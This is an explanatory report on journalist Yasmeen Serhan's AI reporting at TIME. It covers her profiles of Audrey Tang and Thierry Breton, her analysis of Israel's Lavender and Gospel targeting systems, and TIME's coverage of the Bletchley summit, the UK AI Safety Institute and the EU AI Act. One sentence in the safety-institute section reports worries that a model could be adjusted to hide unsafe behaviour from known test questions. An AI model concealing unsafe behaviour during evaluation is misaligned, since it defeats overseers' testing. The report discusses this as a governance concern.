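# Yasmeen Serhan's AI reporting and TIME's coverage of the UK AI Safety Summit and European AI politics

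## Serhan's career and the AI work that carries her name

Yasmeen Serhan is an American-British journalist who became digital features editor at Reuters in January 2025. From 2017 until then, she wrote about foreign affairs from London, first for The Atlantic and then for TIME. Artificial intelligence was a small part of that work, but her years at TIME overlapped with two events that made AI a central issue in European politics. The first was the Bletchley summit of 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. TIME's *Matt Clifford*, a profile of the summit's lead negotiator, describes the summit as a meeting of world leaders and technology executives on reducing AI's risks. The second was the passage of the EU AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is and adds rules for general-purpose models.

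TIME's known news reports on the UK AI Safety Summit and European AI politics were written by two of Serhan's colleagues, Billy Perrigo and Will Henshall. They also covered deepfakes in elections, meaning audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. An account of Serhan's own AI reporting therefore has to begin by establishing which articles she wrote.

### From The Atlantic to TIME

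*Reuters hires Serhan as digital features editor* (Roush, 2025), a notice on a news-industry site, outlines her career. Serhan started at The Atlantic as an editorial fellow on its news desk in Washington. In 2017 she helped launch the magazine's London bureau as a reporter on Britain and Europe, and as a staff writer there she focused on populism and nationalism. She then became a London correspondent for TIME. Roush lists her subjects as the far right, autocracy, declining democracies, Brexit, vaccine nationalism and protest movements.

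Some of her Atlantic pieces also ran on Defense One, a site about defence policy. Defense One's *Author Archive* includes one on Sir Kim Darroch, the British ambassador President Trump refused to deal with any longer, one on what foreign police forces could teach the United States, and two on the strained alliance between Washington and London. These are diplomatic and political pieces that do not cover technology.

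TIME's author page, *Yasmeen Serhan*, still lists her as a staff writer in the London bureau, a job she has left. It describes her beat as foreign affairs, with an emphasis on the future of democracies and rising authoritarianism, and lists 15 articles dated from 18 September to 18 December 2024. Nine concern Israel, Gaza or Lebanon. Four are about Donald Trump and the American election, mostly as seen from abroad. The other two are about persecuted activists: Narges Mohammadi, the Nobel laureate in an Iranian prison, and Mahrang Baloch, whom the Pakistani authorities stopped from leaving the country.

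Only one of the 15 articles is about AI, the December article on Israel's use of it in Gaza, which is also one of the nine on the region. That count is a rough measure of her interest in AI, because those three months included a presidential election and the first anniversary of the 7 October attack, and either could have left a foreign correspondent less time for other subjects. The page also goes back only to her last months at TIME, so it doesn't show how often she wrote about AI before then.

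### Eighteen names on one page

A byline names the journalist or journalists responsible for an article. Readers know who answers for a piece with one name on it, but a byline with many names shows only that each person had some part in the work, possibly a small one.

TIME published the first edition of TIME100 AI, its annual list of 100 influential people in AI, on 7 September 2023. *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023), published the same day by the magazine's editor in chief, describes how editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources, cut hundreds of nominations down to the final group, and interviewed nearly everyone in it. Serhan was one of 18 writers credited collectively for the list in the print issue of 9 October 2023.

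Library catalogues record that shared credit in a misleading way. The Czech Academy of Sciences' catalogue lists all 18 names as authors of a two-page profile of the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (Perrigo, Bergengruen and colleagues, 2023). It does the same for a single page on Rumman Chowdhury, who organises public tests in which people try to make AI systems misbehave (Perrigo, Campbell and colleagues, 2023). The Jio Institute, an Indian university, has a similar record for *Elham Tabassi*, a one-page profile of a scientist at the American standards agency (Popli, Bergengruen and colleagues, 2023). Anyone who searched these catalogues for Serhan's name would find her credited on all three profiles and could easily take her for a technology reporter.

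A name listed out of alphabetical order may be that of the profile's writer. In the Chiang record, Perrigo comes first and the other 17 names follow alphabetically, and in the Tabassi record Nik Popli comes first in the same way. Serhan's name stays in alphabetical order in all three records, between Astha Rajvanshi and Simmone Shah, which suggests that she wrote none of the profiles. This is weak evidence on its own, since a database can reorder names for many reasons, and the guess doesn't explain why Vera Bergengruen comes last in the Chowdhury record.

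The web edition is better evidence because each profile has its own byline. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) credits the Chiang profile to Perrigo alone, which fits the guess about the order of names and rules out Serhan as its writer. It credits Serhan alone with the profile of Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs.

Although Serhan was based in London, other writers are credited with many of the prominent British and European entries. Perrigo wrote about Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce (frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). He also wrote about Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Andrew R. Chow wrote about Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running Inflection AI. Henshall profiled Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer. Henshall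 (2023), in *TIME100 AI 2023*, profiles Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. TIME seems to have assigned entries by expertise in AI more than by geography, and Serhan's entry was about a government minister and the health of a democracy.

### Audrey Tang and the questions about deepfakes

The Tang profile is unusual because the interview behind it is public. Tang routinely recorded and transcribed meetings and put them online, and this one is Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with TIME*. Tang offered to let Serhan edit the transcript before its release, so it may not match the recording word for word. It is still the best evidence of what Serhan wanted to know about AI in 2023.

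Serhan introduced herself as a foreign affairs writer with "a specific focus on democracy and authoritarianism", and said Tang's mention of deepfakes touched on something that really interested her. She asked what risks and opportunities AI held for democracies, how far it could become a tool for authoritarian regimes, and whether governments could use it to strengthen democratic life. She also brought up the European Union's AI bill and asked what part Taiwan might play in the international debate. Before signing off, she mentioned that Britain was planning an AI conference and said she would like to hear Tang's thoughts on what happened there.

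Tang wanted democracies to warn one another about deepfakes and other manipulated media in the same way that allied governments already share warnings of cyber intrusions. Those governments use a common data format, so that the next target can repair the weakness before it is attacked. Tang wanted a similar system for manipulated media because fakes made with AI would spread too fast for slower methods. Tang also described Cofacts, a fact-checking project whose volunteers could reply to false stories only in their spare time, while the people producing the stories worked full-time. The volunteers had therefore trained a language model to supply the missing context automatically, which left them free to work on improving the model. Tang added that Taiwan had already changed its laws to cover the use of generative AI in election meddling, revenge pornography and financial scams.

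TIME published almost none of this. Its article *Audrey Tang* focuses on another part of the conversation, the Alignment Assemblies that Tang had introduced with the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation. These are online forums where ordinary citizens give their views on how AI should develop. A chatbot takes participants through competing arguments, and they then say in a survey whether they agree with statements such as "AI development should be slowed down by governments". Serhan connects the assemblies to Taiwan's 2015 public consultation on regulating Uber, whose recommendations the government incorporated into its policy. She quotes Tang's argument for the method, that people other than "a few engineers in the top labs" should decide how AI behaves.

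The profile explains how the forums work but offers less evidence of whether they succeed. Its only example of public advice becoming policy is the Uber consultation, which did not concern AI. In the interview, Tang had described the next step, in which participants would meet for a day and agree on norms, and developers could then use the transcript to train a model to follow them. Tang presented this as a possibility, and the profile does not report any model changed in this way. Tang is the only person it quotes.

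### Thierry Breton and the AI Act

A year later, Serhan wrote for the second edition of the list. *Thierry Breton* (Serhan, 2024), published on 5 September 2024, profiles the European commissioner for the internal market, whose job had included steering the AI Act through to adoption. Serhan is the article's sole author, and of her known work it comes closest to European AI policy.

Most of it concerns Breton. He trained as a computer scientist and in the 1980s wrote novels that touched on fake news and generative AI. He tells Serhan, laughing, that one of them, *Vatican III* (1985), turned out "pretty accurate". He went on to run technology and telecoms companies and serve as France's minister of the economy, finance and industry. Serhan argues that this background suited him to a years-long negotiation involving governments, companies and researchers. Breton likewise says that the people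 across the table had at various times been his partners, competitors and customers, and that his time as a minister had taught him to defend the general interest.

Serhan writes only briefly about the law itself, calling it the world's first AI law and the most comprehensive so far, and noting that it had come into force that August. She explains the last stage, the "trilogue", in which EU officials look for a text that the European Parliament, the Commission and the 27 member states can all accept. It took 38 hours, which Breton calls the longest in European history. He casts himself as an "honest broker" between the parties.

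The Breton profile reports how long the talks ran but very little about what the parties disagreed on. It names transparency, data privacy and misinformation as issues in the wider process, but does not explain the Act's levels of risk or its rules for general-purpose models. It attributes the claim that the law balances innovation against the public interest to Breton, who had every reason to make it, and includes no objection from a company, campaigner or member of parliament. Some of these limits come from the format, a short entry explaining why someone is on a list of influential people, and the Tang profile shares them. As a source on the Act, the Breton profile is useful for the commissioner's view of his own role and little else.

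In its 2024 list, TIME again credited its technology reporters with the entries on the heads of the largest AI companies. Perrigo wrote those on Sam Altman, Satya Nadella, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg.

### Which subjects have an article under her name

Serhan is the only credited writer of at least three AI pieces at TIME: the 2023 profile of Tang, the September 2024 profile of Breton, and the December 2024 article on Gaza. They cover public consultation on AI in Taiwan, the making of the EU AI Act as Commissioner Breton saw it, and military AI. She has no known articles on the Bletchley summit or election deepfakes, although she knew the summit was coming and had questioned a minister about such deepfakes.

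Serhan may have written more about AI than is known. Her author page starts 13 days too late to include the Breton profile, so it could also be missing other articles from 2023 or early 2024. Her job as TIME's foreign affairs writer in London is not a reason to assume that the magazine's reporting on these subjects was hers.

### AI at Reuters

Her current job may involve more AI journalism than her last one. She oversees recurring series at Reuters on global news and culture, AI, sports and personal finance, according to *Wire News Editor*, a profile from USC Dornsife, where she studied international relations. This makes AI a regular part of her job, which it never was at TIME.

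Her work as a features editor is also harder to trace, because an editor typically commissions articles, questions the reporting and reshapes drafts, while the reporter gets the byline. On her Bluesky account, Serhan gives her title and says she previously covered foreign affairs at TIME and The Atlantic. One post promotes a cultural piece, an interview with the Michelin Guide's international director for the Reuters series Culture Current. No Reuters feature on AI is known to name her as writer or editor.

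## Her December 2024 article on Israel's use of AI in Gaza

On 18 December 2024, TIME published Serhan's *How Israel Uses AI in Gaza*, her only known article on military AI. Serhan (2024) argues that software helps the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) find targets far faster than before, and that the officers who should check its suggestions tend to defer to it. She warns that other armies may come to treat this as normal.

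### How the argument runs

The programs Serhan describes suggest targets, and people then approve the strikes. She distinguishes them at the start from killer robots and autonomous drones. "The Gospel" (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings that militants may be using. "Lavender" picks out suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups, including foot soldiers. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracks those people through their phones so that the air force can strike them, often at home with their families.

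Tal Mimran, a lecturer at Hebrew University and former IDF legal adviser, tells Serhan that between 2010 and 2015 about 20 intelligence officers needed some 250 days to gather 200 to 250 targets. He says AI now does that in a week, which would make it about 36 times as fast. Other estimates differ widely. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, estimates that the Gospel produces up to 100 targets a day, while human analysts produce about 50 a year, a factor of more than 700. Serhan says only that the programs "may help explain" the pace of the bombing.

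Her central concern is how well humans check the software's suggested targets. Officers had said they deferred to Lavender although they knew it was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on a target, which could mean confirming only that the person was male. Serhan relates this to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Adil Haque, a scholar of the laws of war, tells her that the law forbids attacking anyone without very strong evidence that the person is a lawful target. The software can lead an analyst to presume instead that the person is a lawful target unless something obvious suggests otherwise.

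Serhan also gives some evidence on the other side. She writes that more information could make strikes more accurate, and that the IDF had apparently used AI in its 2021 war in Gaza, when 232 Palestinians died. She attributes much of the difference between the wars to the rules. In 2021 Israel often dropped a small charge on a roof to warn residents to leave, and in 2023 it suspended some of these precautions. The comparison is useful because both wars involved AI, though the first lasted only 11 days. It is weaker where she quotes a UN official praising the "huge sophistication" of the 2021 strikes. She calls him the head of UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees, but the Times of Israel story she links to identifies him as its Gaza chief. She also leaves out his apology for the remark, which the story reports.

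The article ends with the argument about norms. Serhan notes that Ukraine also uses targeting software, and that the treaties on war don't specify which tools an army may use. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, tells her that today's systems are probably modest compared with future ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a new legal instrument, and its adviser Alexi Drew cites the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as proof that governments can restrict their own weapons.

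### What Serhan reported herself

Serhan's own reporting consists mainly of interviews with experts. Her most newsworthy finding came from Mimran and another attendee of a May 2024 conference in Jerusalem, who told her that a senior military official there had likened the tools to "glorified Excel sheets". She also obtained statements from the IDF and from Senator Peter Welch, who had proposed a bill requiring the Pentagon to catalogue its AI systems and their risks.

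Serhan's account of how officers used Lavender comes entirely from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. His *‘Lavender’* (2024), published that April by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, described an AI system that had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza with little human oversight. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. Serhan interviewed Abraham but quotes no officer who had used the system, so her article does not independently confirm his findings.

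She is also slightly imprecise about her sources. She writes that +972 first detailed the systems a year earlier, which is true of the Gospel but not of Lavender or Where's Daddy?, which Abraham revealed in April 2024. She also writes that the IDF has acknowledged developing all three, but IDF (2024), the military's fullest public account, covers only the Gospel and Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not confirm other technical details.

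Serhan points out that the IDF did not specifically dispute the 10% error rate or the 20-second check. The IDF statement she quotes, about analysts verifying that targets meet legal definitions, matches word for word a passage in its reply to the Guardian eight months earlier. The press office seems to have reused a standard answer, so its silence on those figures may not be an admission. Serhan leaves out two other parts of that reply, in which the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies "terrorist operatives" and said it assesses expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

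### From surveillance data to an approved strike

Lavender and the Gospel are decision-support systems, software that suggests an action and leaves approval to a person. Human Rights Watch used a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, to reconstruct how Lavender probably works. It believes the presentation showed either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

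The method is called positive-unlabelled learning. Analysts give the algorithm data on people they already suspect of belonging to an armed group, and on a much larger population whose status they don't know. The algorithm looks for characteristics the suspects share and then searches for them in everyone else. In a book, Unit 8200's commander suggested characteristics such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant.

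Officers then choose the score above which a person counts as a potential target. Other software links the person to a home and alerts an officer when that person enters it. The officer checks the target and looks at the expected number of civilian deaths before the strike goes ahead.

Less is known about the Gospel. Human Rights Watch says it lists military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian buildings that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. The division between a system for people and a system for buildings may be too simple. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, described the Gospel as an umbrella system that took in estimates from the various algorithms and that analysts could query.

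Automation bias arises when the officer reviews the suggestion. Human Rights Watch attributes it partly to a belief that machines are more neutral than people. One of Abraham's sources, a senior officer he calls B., expressed that belief when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

But much of what the officers described was policy. About two weeks into the war, they said, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists and essentially asked them to treat its output as an order, without examining the intelligence behind it. Commanders also shouted at them for more targets. Serhan's wording, that officers "found themselves deferring", makes this sound more like a habit of mind than Abraham's report does. The distinction affects the remedy, because training can make an analyst more sceptical but won't help much if his superiors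 have told him to skip the check.

Abraham's sources said that in the one remaining check, officers confirmed the target was male, because the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. This check could not catch the most serious mistakes, since a civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass it.

### What 37,000 and 10% leave unknown

Abraham reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Serhan omits that number, but other accounts often pair it with the 10% error rate she does use. Multiplying the two gives 3,700 people wrongly marked, but the figures measure different things.

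Four of Abraham's six sources gave the figure of 37,000. B. said this was the system's peak and that the total changed all the time, depending on how broadly officers defined a Hamas operative. On days without enough targets, they lowered the threshold and the system marked more people, sometimes including police and civil defence workers.

The 10% comes from a check done before the army gave its approval. Intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found it right about 90% of the time. If the sample contained 300 people, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000.

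The larger uncertainty is whether the sample resembled the full list. Lowering the threshold brings in people who look less like known militants, so the error rate probably rose whenever officers did so. It is also unclear what the reviewers counted as correct. Abraham says in one place that they checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the 10% wrongly marked were not in its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers, which would make the system more likely to mistake government employees for militants.

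The 3,700 figure is also not a count of deaths, since the two figures don't show how many of the marked people Israel attacked and leave out relatives and neighbours who died in the same strikes. Errors could also arise after people were marked. B. said that a target might give his phone to a son or brother, and that the air force would then bomb that relative at home instead.

### The case that people chose the targets

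The IDF denies that software chooses whom to kill. It says that the Gospel suggests buildings for an analyst to research, and that Lavender is a database that combines existing intelligence on people. According to the IDF, the analyst must examine the evidence independently. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the military advantage against the expected civilian harm. The IDF says that the tools reduce errors and that neither can be the sole basis for identifying a target.

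Michael Schmitt, the West Point scholar whom Serhan cites, makes the strongest legal defence in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He argues that the 20 seconds may be one step in a long sequence, and that nobody can judge it without knowing what happened before and after. He also says that commanders often trust their own instincts over a machine's output, and suggests that failing to use such tools could in some circumstances breach the duty to take precautions. Serhan cites him in only one sentence, on accuracy, and omits his objection to the 20-second figure, which bears directly on her argument. But Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the systems. He relies partly on the IDF's own explanations, so he cannot confirm that officers followed the procedure.

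Abraham's sources said that officers could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths when targeting a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 when targeting a commander. According to a defence of Israeli targeting in The Cipher Brief, a strike within such a limit would still need its own assessment of proportionality.

Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, doubted that the Gospel could weigh many kinds of intelligence and produce finished targets. In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, he argued that such a system would be far ahead of anything other armies used, and that commanders would be unlikely to trust it. He thought it much more likely that software found patterns in the data and people created the targets. That article covered only the Gospel and was written before the Lavender report appeared, so it is a poor answer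 to Abraham's findings. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in July 2024, Sylvia wrote that the later reporting had challenged many assumptions, and that the sheer number of strikes suggested people were not thoroughly analysing each target. His first article did not defend the bombing, since he held that Israeli personnel had knowingly approved every strike.

The weakest part of the military's position is its claim to have no AI that predicts whether someone is a terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 presentation, in which an Israeli officer described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". It is harder to establish what officers did with the results. The IDF describes its written rules, while Abraham's sources describe what they say happened in the first weeks of the war. These accounts could both be true, since officers may not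 have followed the rules. Outsiders would need records of individual decisions to settle the matter, and they don't have them.

### What later investigations added

Some later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast from late 2025, he said the New York Times had confirmed that the army permitted killing up to 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking target. This strengthens the evidence about the army's rules, but not about Lavender's accuracy. The host, Ben Reiff, credited Abraham with revealing an internal Israeli intelligence database that implied 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure covers all the dead, so it doesn't show what effect AI had.

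By 2026 the number of witnesses had grown. CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports that the Israeli-made film *NAZA* draws on conversations with 24 military or intelligence whistleblowers. The film-makers keep the whistleblowers anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they include any of Abraham's six. The legal criticism has also become more direct. Schmitt had found nothing inherently unlawful in using Lavender, and Human Rights Watch had warned in 2024 that the tools risked breaking the laws of war. In September 2026 the German site netzpolitik.org published *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about an analysis that concluded Lavender does violate those laws.

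The most recent work puts more of the responsibility on political leaders. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), a summary by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, gives his account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets hit, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When told that these were the approved targets, he replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings flattened. The summary says the AI systems then came into use, but the IDF dates the Gospel's first operational use to 2021, so their use presumably expanded at that point.

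If that account is right, the demand for more targets came first and the software helped to meet it. Abraham had similarly told Serhan that people chose to bomb family homes and AI let them do it on a very large scale. GRIP concluded that the destruction might have been the same without AI, and that nobody can know.

### New norm, or old questions about judgement?

Serhan's prediction has held up best on the spread of the technology. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, an Israeli colonel describes extensive use of AI in the 2026 campaign in Iran and Lebanon. The Pentagon has a comparable targeting system, Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon ordered all oversight of Maven to be moved into a single office.

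Common use of similar software would not be enough to establish a norm. The brief checks and the reported acceptance of many civilian deaths alarmed Serhan's experts, but her article does not show another army adopting either practice. She cites experts who describe AI's role in Ukraine as mainly "supportive and informational", and she notes that fighting there was largely confined to battlefields. Her headline's claim that Gaza "might" show the future of warfare is about as strong as her evidence allows.

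The article is better read as being about human judgement in systems that armies already use. Its opening, the 20-second check and Haque's explanation all fit this reading, though the passages on regulation concern more advanced future weapons. Serhan gives much less attention to accountability. She mentions the ICRC's call for it and describes Welch's bill, but she doesn't ask who would answer for a strike on a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked: the analyst who approved him as a target, the commander who ordered the attack, or the officers who set the threshold.

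## What TIME reported on the Bletchley summit, the EU AI Act and election deepfakes

Apart from her Breton profile, Serhan has no known article on the Bletchley or Seoul summits, British AI policy, the EU AI Act or election deepfakes. Her colleagues wrote the other known articles, which are not evidence of her opinions.

Billy Perrigo wrote the main report from Bletchley and, in January 2025, a longer one on the UK AI Safety Institute. Will Henshall, then an editorial fellow covering technology, wrote the reports on the AI Act and election deepfakes. His author page, TIME's *Will Henshall*, lists 20 articles from 21 September to 15 December 2023, all about AI. The Week's *Rishi Sunak’s gambit* credits Astha Rajvanshi with a June 2023 TIME piece on the prime minister's plan to host the summit.

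### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that the Bletchley Declaration was a statement of shared concern. The officials who met at Bletchley Park did not try to agree on enforceable rules. The signatories, including the United States, China and India, accepted that AI poses both short-term and longer-term risks and promised to work together to identify and reduce them. They also affirmed that the makers of powerful systems are responsible for ensuring they are safe. Some other TIME articles count 29 signatory countries, apparently because they include the European Union.

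Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made three further announcements on the second day. AI companies had agreed to give governments early access to their models for safety tests. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce would become a permanent testing body, the UK AI Safety Institute. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would chair a group writing a report on the scientific consensus about frontier AI.

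Perrigo treated early access as Sunak's biggest success but found little substance in it. Sunak had already announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, and he did not explain whether or how the new agreement differed. He also did not say what access meant. It could mean receiving a model's weights, the numbers set during training, which would let officials run the model themselves and study its inner workings. Or it could mean only sending the model questions through the company's interface and reading the answers. Sunak's office did not immediately reply to TIME's request for comment.

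TIME later reported, in a profile of the negotiator Matt Clifford, that nine companies had agreed at Bletchley to share their models with government safety institutes before release. The agreement covered more companies than the three Sunak had named in June, and governments besides Britain's, but it was still voluntary.

The United States made its own announcements that week. On Monday, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to notify the government when training potentially dangerous models and to share their safety test results. On Wednesday, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute in a speech in London, saying it would write guidelines for evaluating risks. Perrigo thought these moves threatened to overshadow Britain's claim to lead the world on AI safety. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, played that down, telling him, "This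 isn’t about hoarding, this is about sharing." But Biden's order went further than the promise Sunak had obtained, because it imposed a duty on companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Britain also had mixed aims. On the eve of the summit, the technology minister, Michelle Donelan, told industry figures at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's benefits. Perrigo thought the government was trying to look serious about AI's dangers while assuring companies that Britain welcomed their business.

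### Praise and objections

The main discussions were private, so Perrigo relied on participants' accounts. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, who is well known for warning that AI could threaten human survival, gave the most positive one. He called the summit "something really phenomenal" and was impressed by how many senior people had come and how widely they agreed on the need to cooperate. He also said that the summit was for groundwork and that governments made policy elsewhere.

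Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society groups at a supposedly global conversation were American or British. She also found most of the important decisions opaque, even though she attended. Her complaint is compatible with Leahy's praise, because he was judging whether governments and companies had begun to cooperate, not who had a say in it.

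Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, went further and said that industry had completely captured the conversation. She feared that companies would shape regulation to protect their own position. But she welcomed the fact that the final agenda and the Declaration also covered harms AI was already causing, after early signs had suggested a summit almost entirely about distant dangers. Critics outside the industry may have had some influence on this change, though Perrigo doesn't report who brought it about.

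Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objected to the choice of venue. British codebreakers had worked at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and she argued that successive governments had used that history to justify surveillance and more technological control. In his own commentary, Perrigo notes that the wartime agency became GCHQ, the intelligence service that later took part in indiscriminate mass surveillance, and suggests this as a better comparison if the summit fails. His commentary is harsher than his headline, which describes the progress as "limited, but meaningful".

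The delegates also disagreed about whether companies should publish powerful models for anyone to use. Supporters of publication say it speeds up safety research and stops a few firms from monopolising the technology, while opponents consider the most advanced models too dangerous to release. Jess Whittlestone, the think-tank policy head whom Henshall had profiled for TIME100 AI, told Perrigo that the summit had not left enough time to reach more agreement on this.

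Outside assessments of the summit were also divided. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an essay from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, concluded that despite the complaints, the summit had "moved the world forward on AI safety".

### China's place at the table

China's attendance was one of the summit's clearer diplomatic results. *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, by Henshall and London bureau reporter Anna Gordon, describes the American commerce secretary sharing a stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. TIME published the article the day after the meeting. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had criticised him for inviting China. Sunak replied that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

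Henshall and Gordon found signs of conflict in Wu's speech. He defended the open release of models, which benefits China, and said all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, took the second remark as a reference to US limits on selling advanced chips to China, which the US had tightened two weeks earlier. Drexel thought the two countries were unlikely to cooperate. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was more hopeful, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were enemies.

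Trager's example shows that rivals can make such an agreement. But unlike the nuclear treaty, the Bletchley Declaration contained almost no obligations, so China's signature is weak evidence of what its government would accept in a binding treaty.

### What came of early access

Perrigo returned to the access promise 14 months later, in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The June 2023 wording was vague because officials and companies had negotiated the phrase but not the technical details. Britain then asked for the model weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite requests from others. Officials found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

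Companies could still watch the tests, and some researchers worried that a company that knew the questions could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model able to give detailed help with the first could do the same with the second.

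By January 2025 the institute had £100 million in public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. It had tested 16 models, at least three before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The promise had therefore led to real testing, but the institute often withheld its results and did not reveal whether companies had acted on them. It could find dangers but could not certify that a model was safe, and it had no legal power to make a company do anything. Irving acknowledged that because testing was voluntary, the institute had a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tested.

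The Labour Party had said it would change this. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology minister that July, told the BBC that Labour would "compel by law" the release of test data to the government, according to TIME's July 2024 guide to the party's AI plans. Six months after the election, no such bill had reached Parliament.

Governments and companies added to the voluntary promises at later summits. At the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies agreed to publish frameworks showing how they would measure the risks of their models. The AI Action Summit in Paris followed in February 2025, after Serhan had left TIME for Reuters. techUK, a trade association, said nearly a hundred countries attended.

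A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how hard it was for outsiders to check such promises. Google released the model in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. More than a month later, it published a 17-page document that mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, released by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind then told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute. However, the companies had promised access before release, and Google's document had not disclosed whether the institute was among the testers.

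### The dispute over powerful models in the AI Act

Meanwhile, in late 2023, negotiators on the EU AI Act were arguing about binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build many different products. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had regulated AI according to its intended use, which was awkward for models with no single use. France, which held the presidency of the Council of member states in 2022, proposed regulating these models regardless of how people used them. In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a text that covered all foundation models.

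By November France had changed its position. Henshall's TIME article of 22 November 2023, *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, drew on a document in which France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves. Companies would publish certain information about their models and sign codes of conduct, with no penalty at first for failing to do so. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* confirms the main points and calls the change a U-turn.

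The three governments argued that early regulation of the models would hold back European companies. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, warned that very large firms could cope with rules that smaller ones could not. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, said the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. But the AI Now Institute had argued, in a report signed by more than 50 experts and institutions, that some harms occur while a company is building a model. If the company violates people's privacy when collecting training data, for example, rules on how customers use the model come too late to prevent it.

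Henshall also reported who stood to gain. Cédric O, President Macron's former digital minister, advised Mistral and owned part of it, and had warned that the Act could "kill" the company. Habeck had appeared at a press conference where the German developer Aleph Alpha announced $500 million in funding. These connections help explain why governments made the argument about small firms so forcefully, though they don't refute it.

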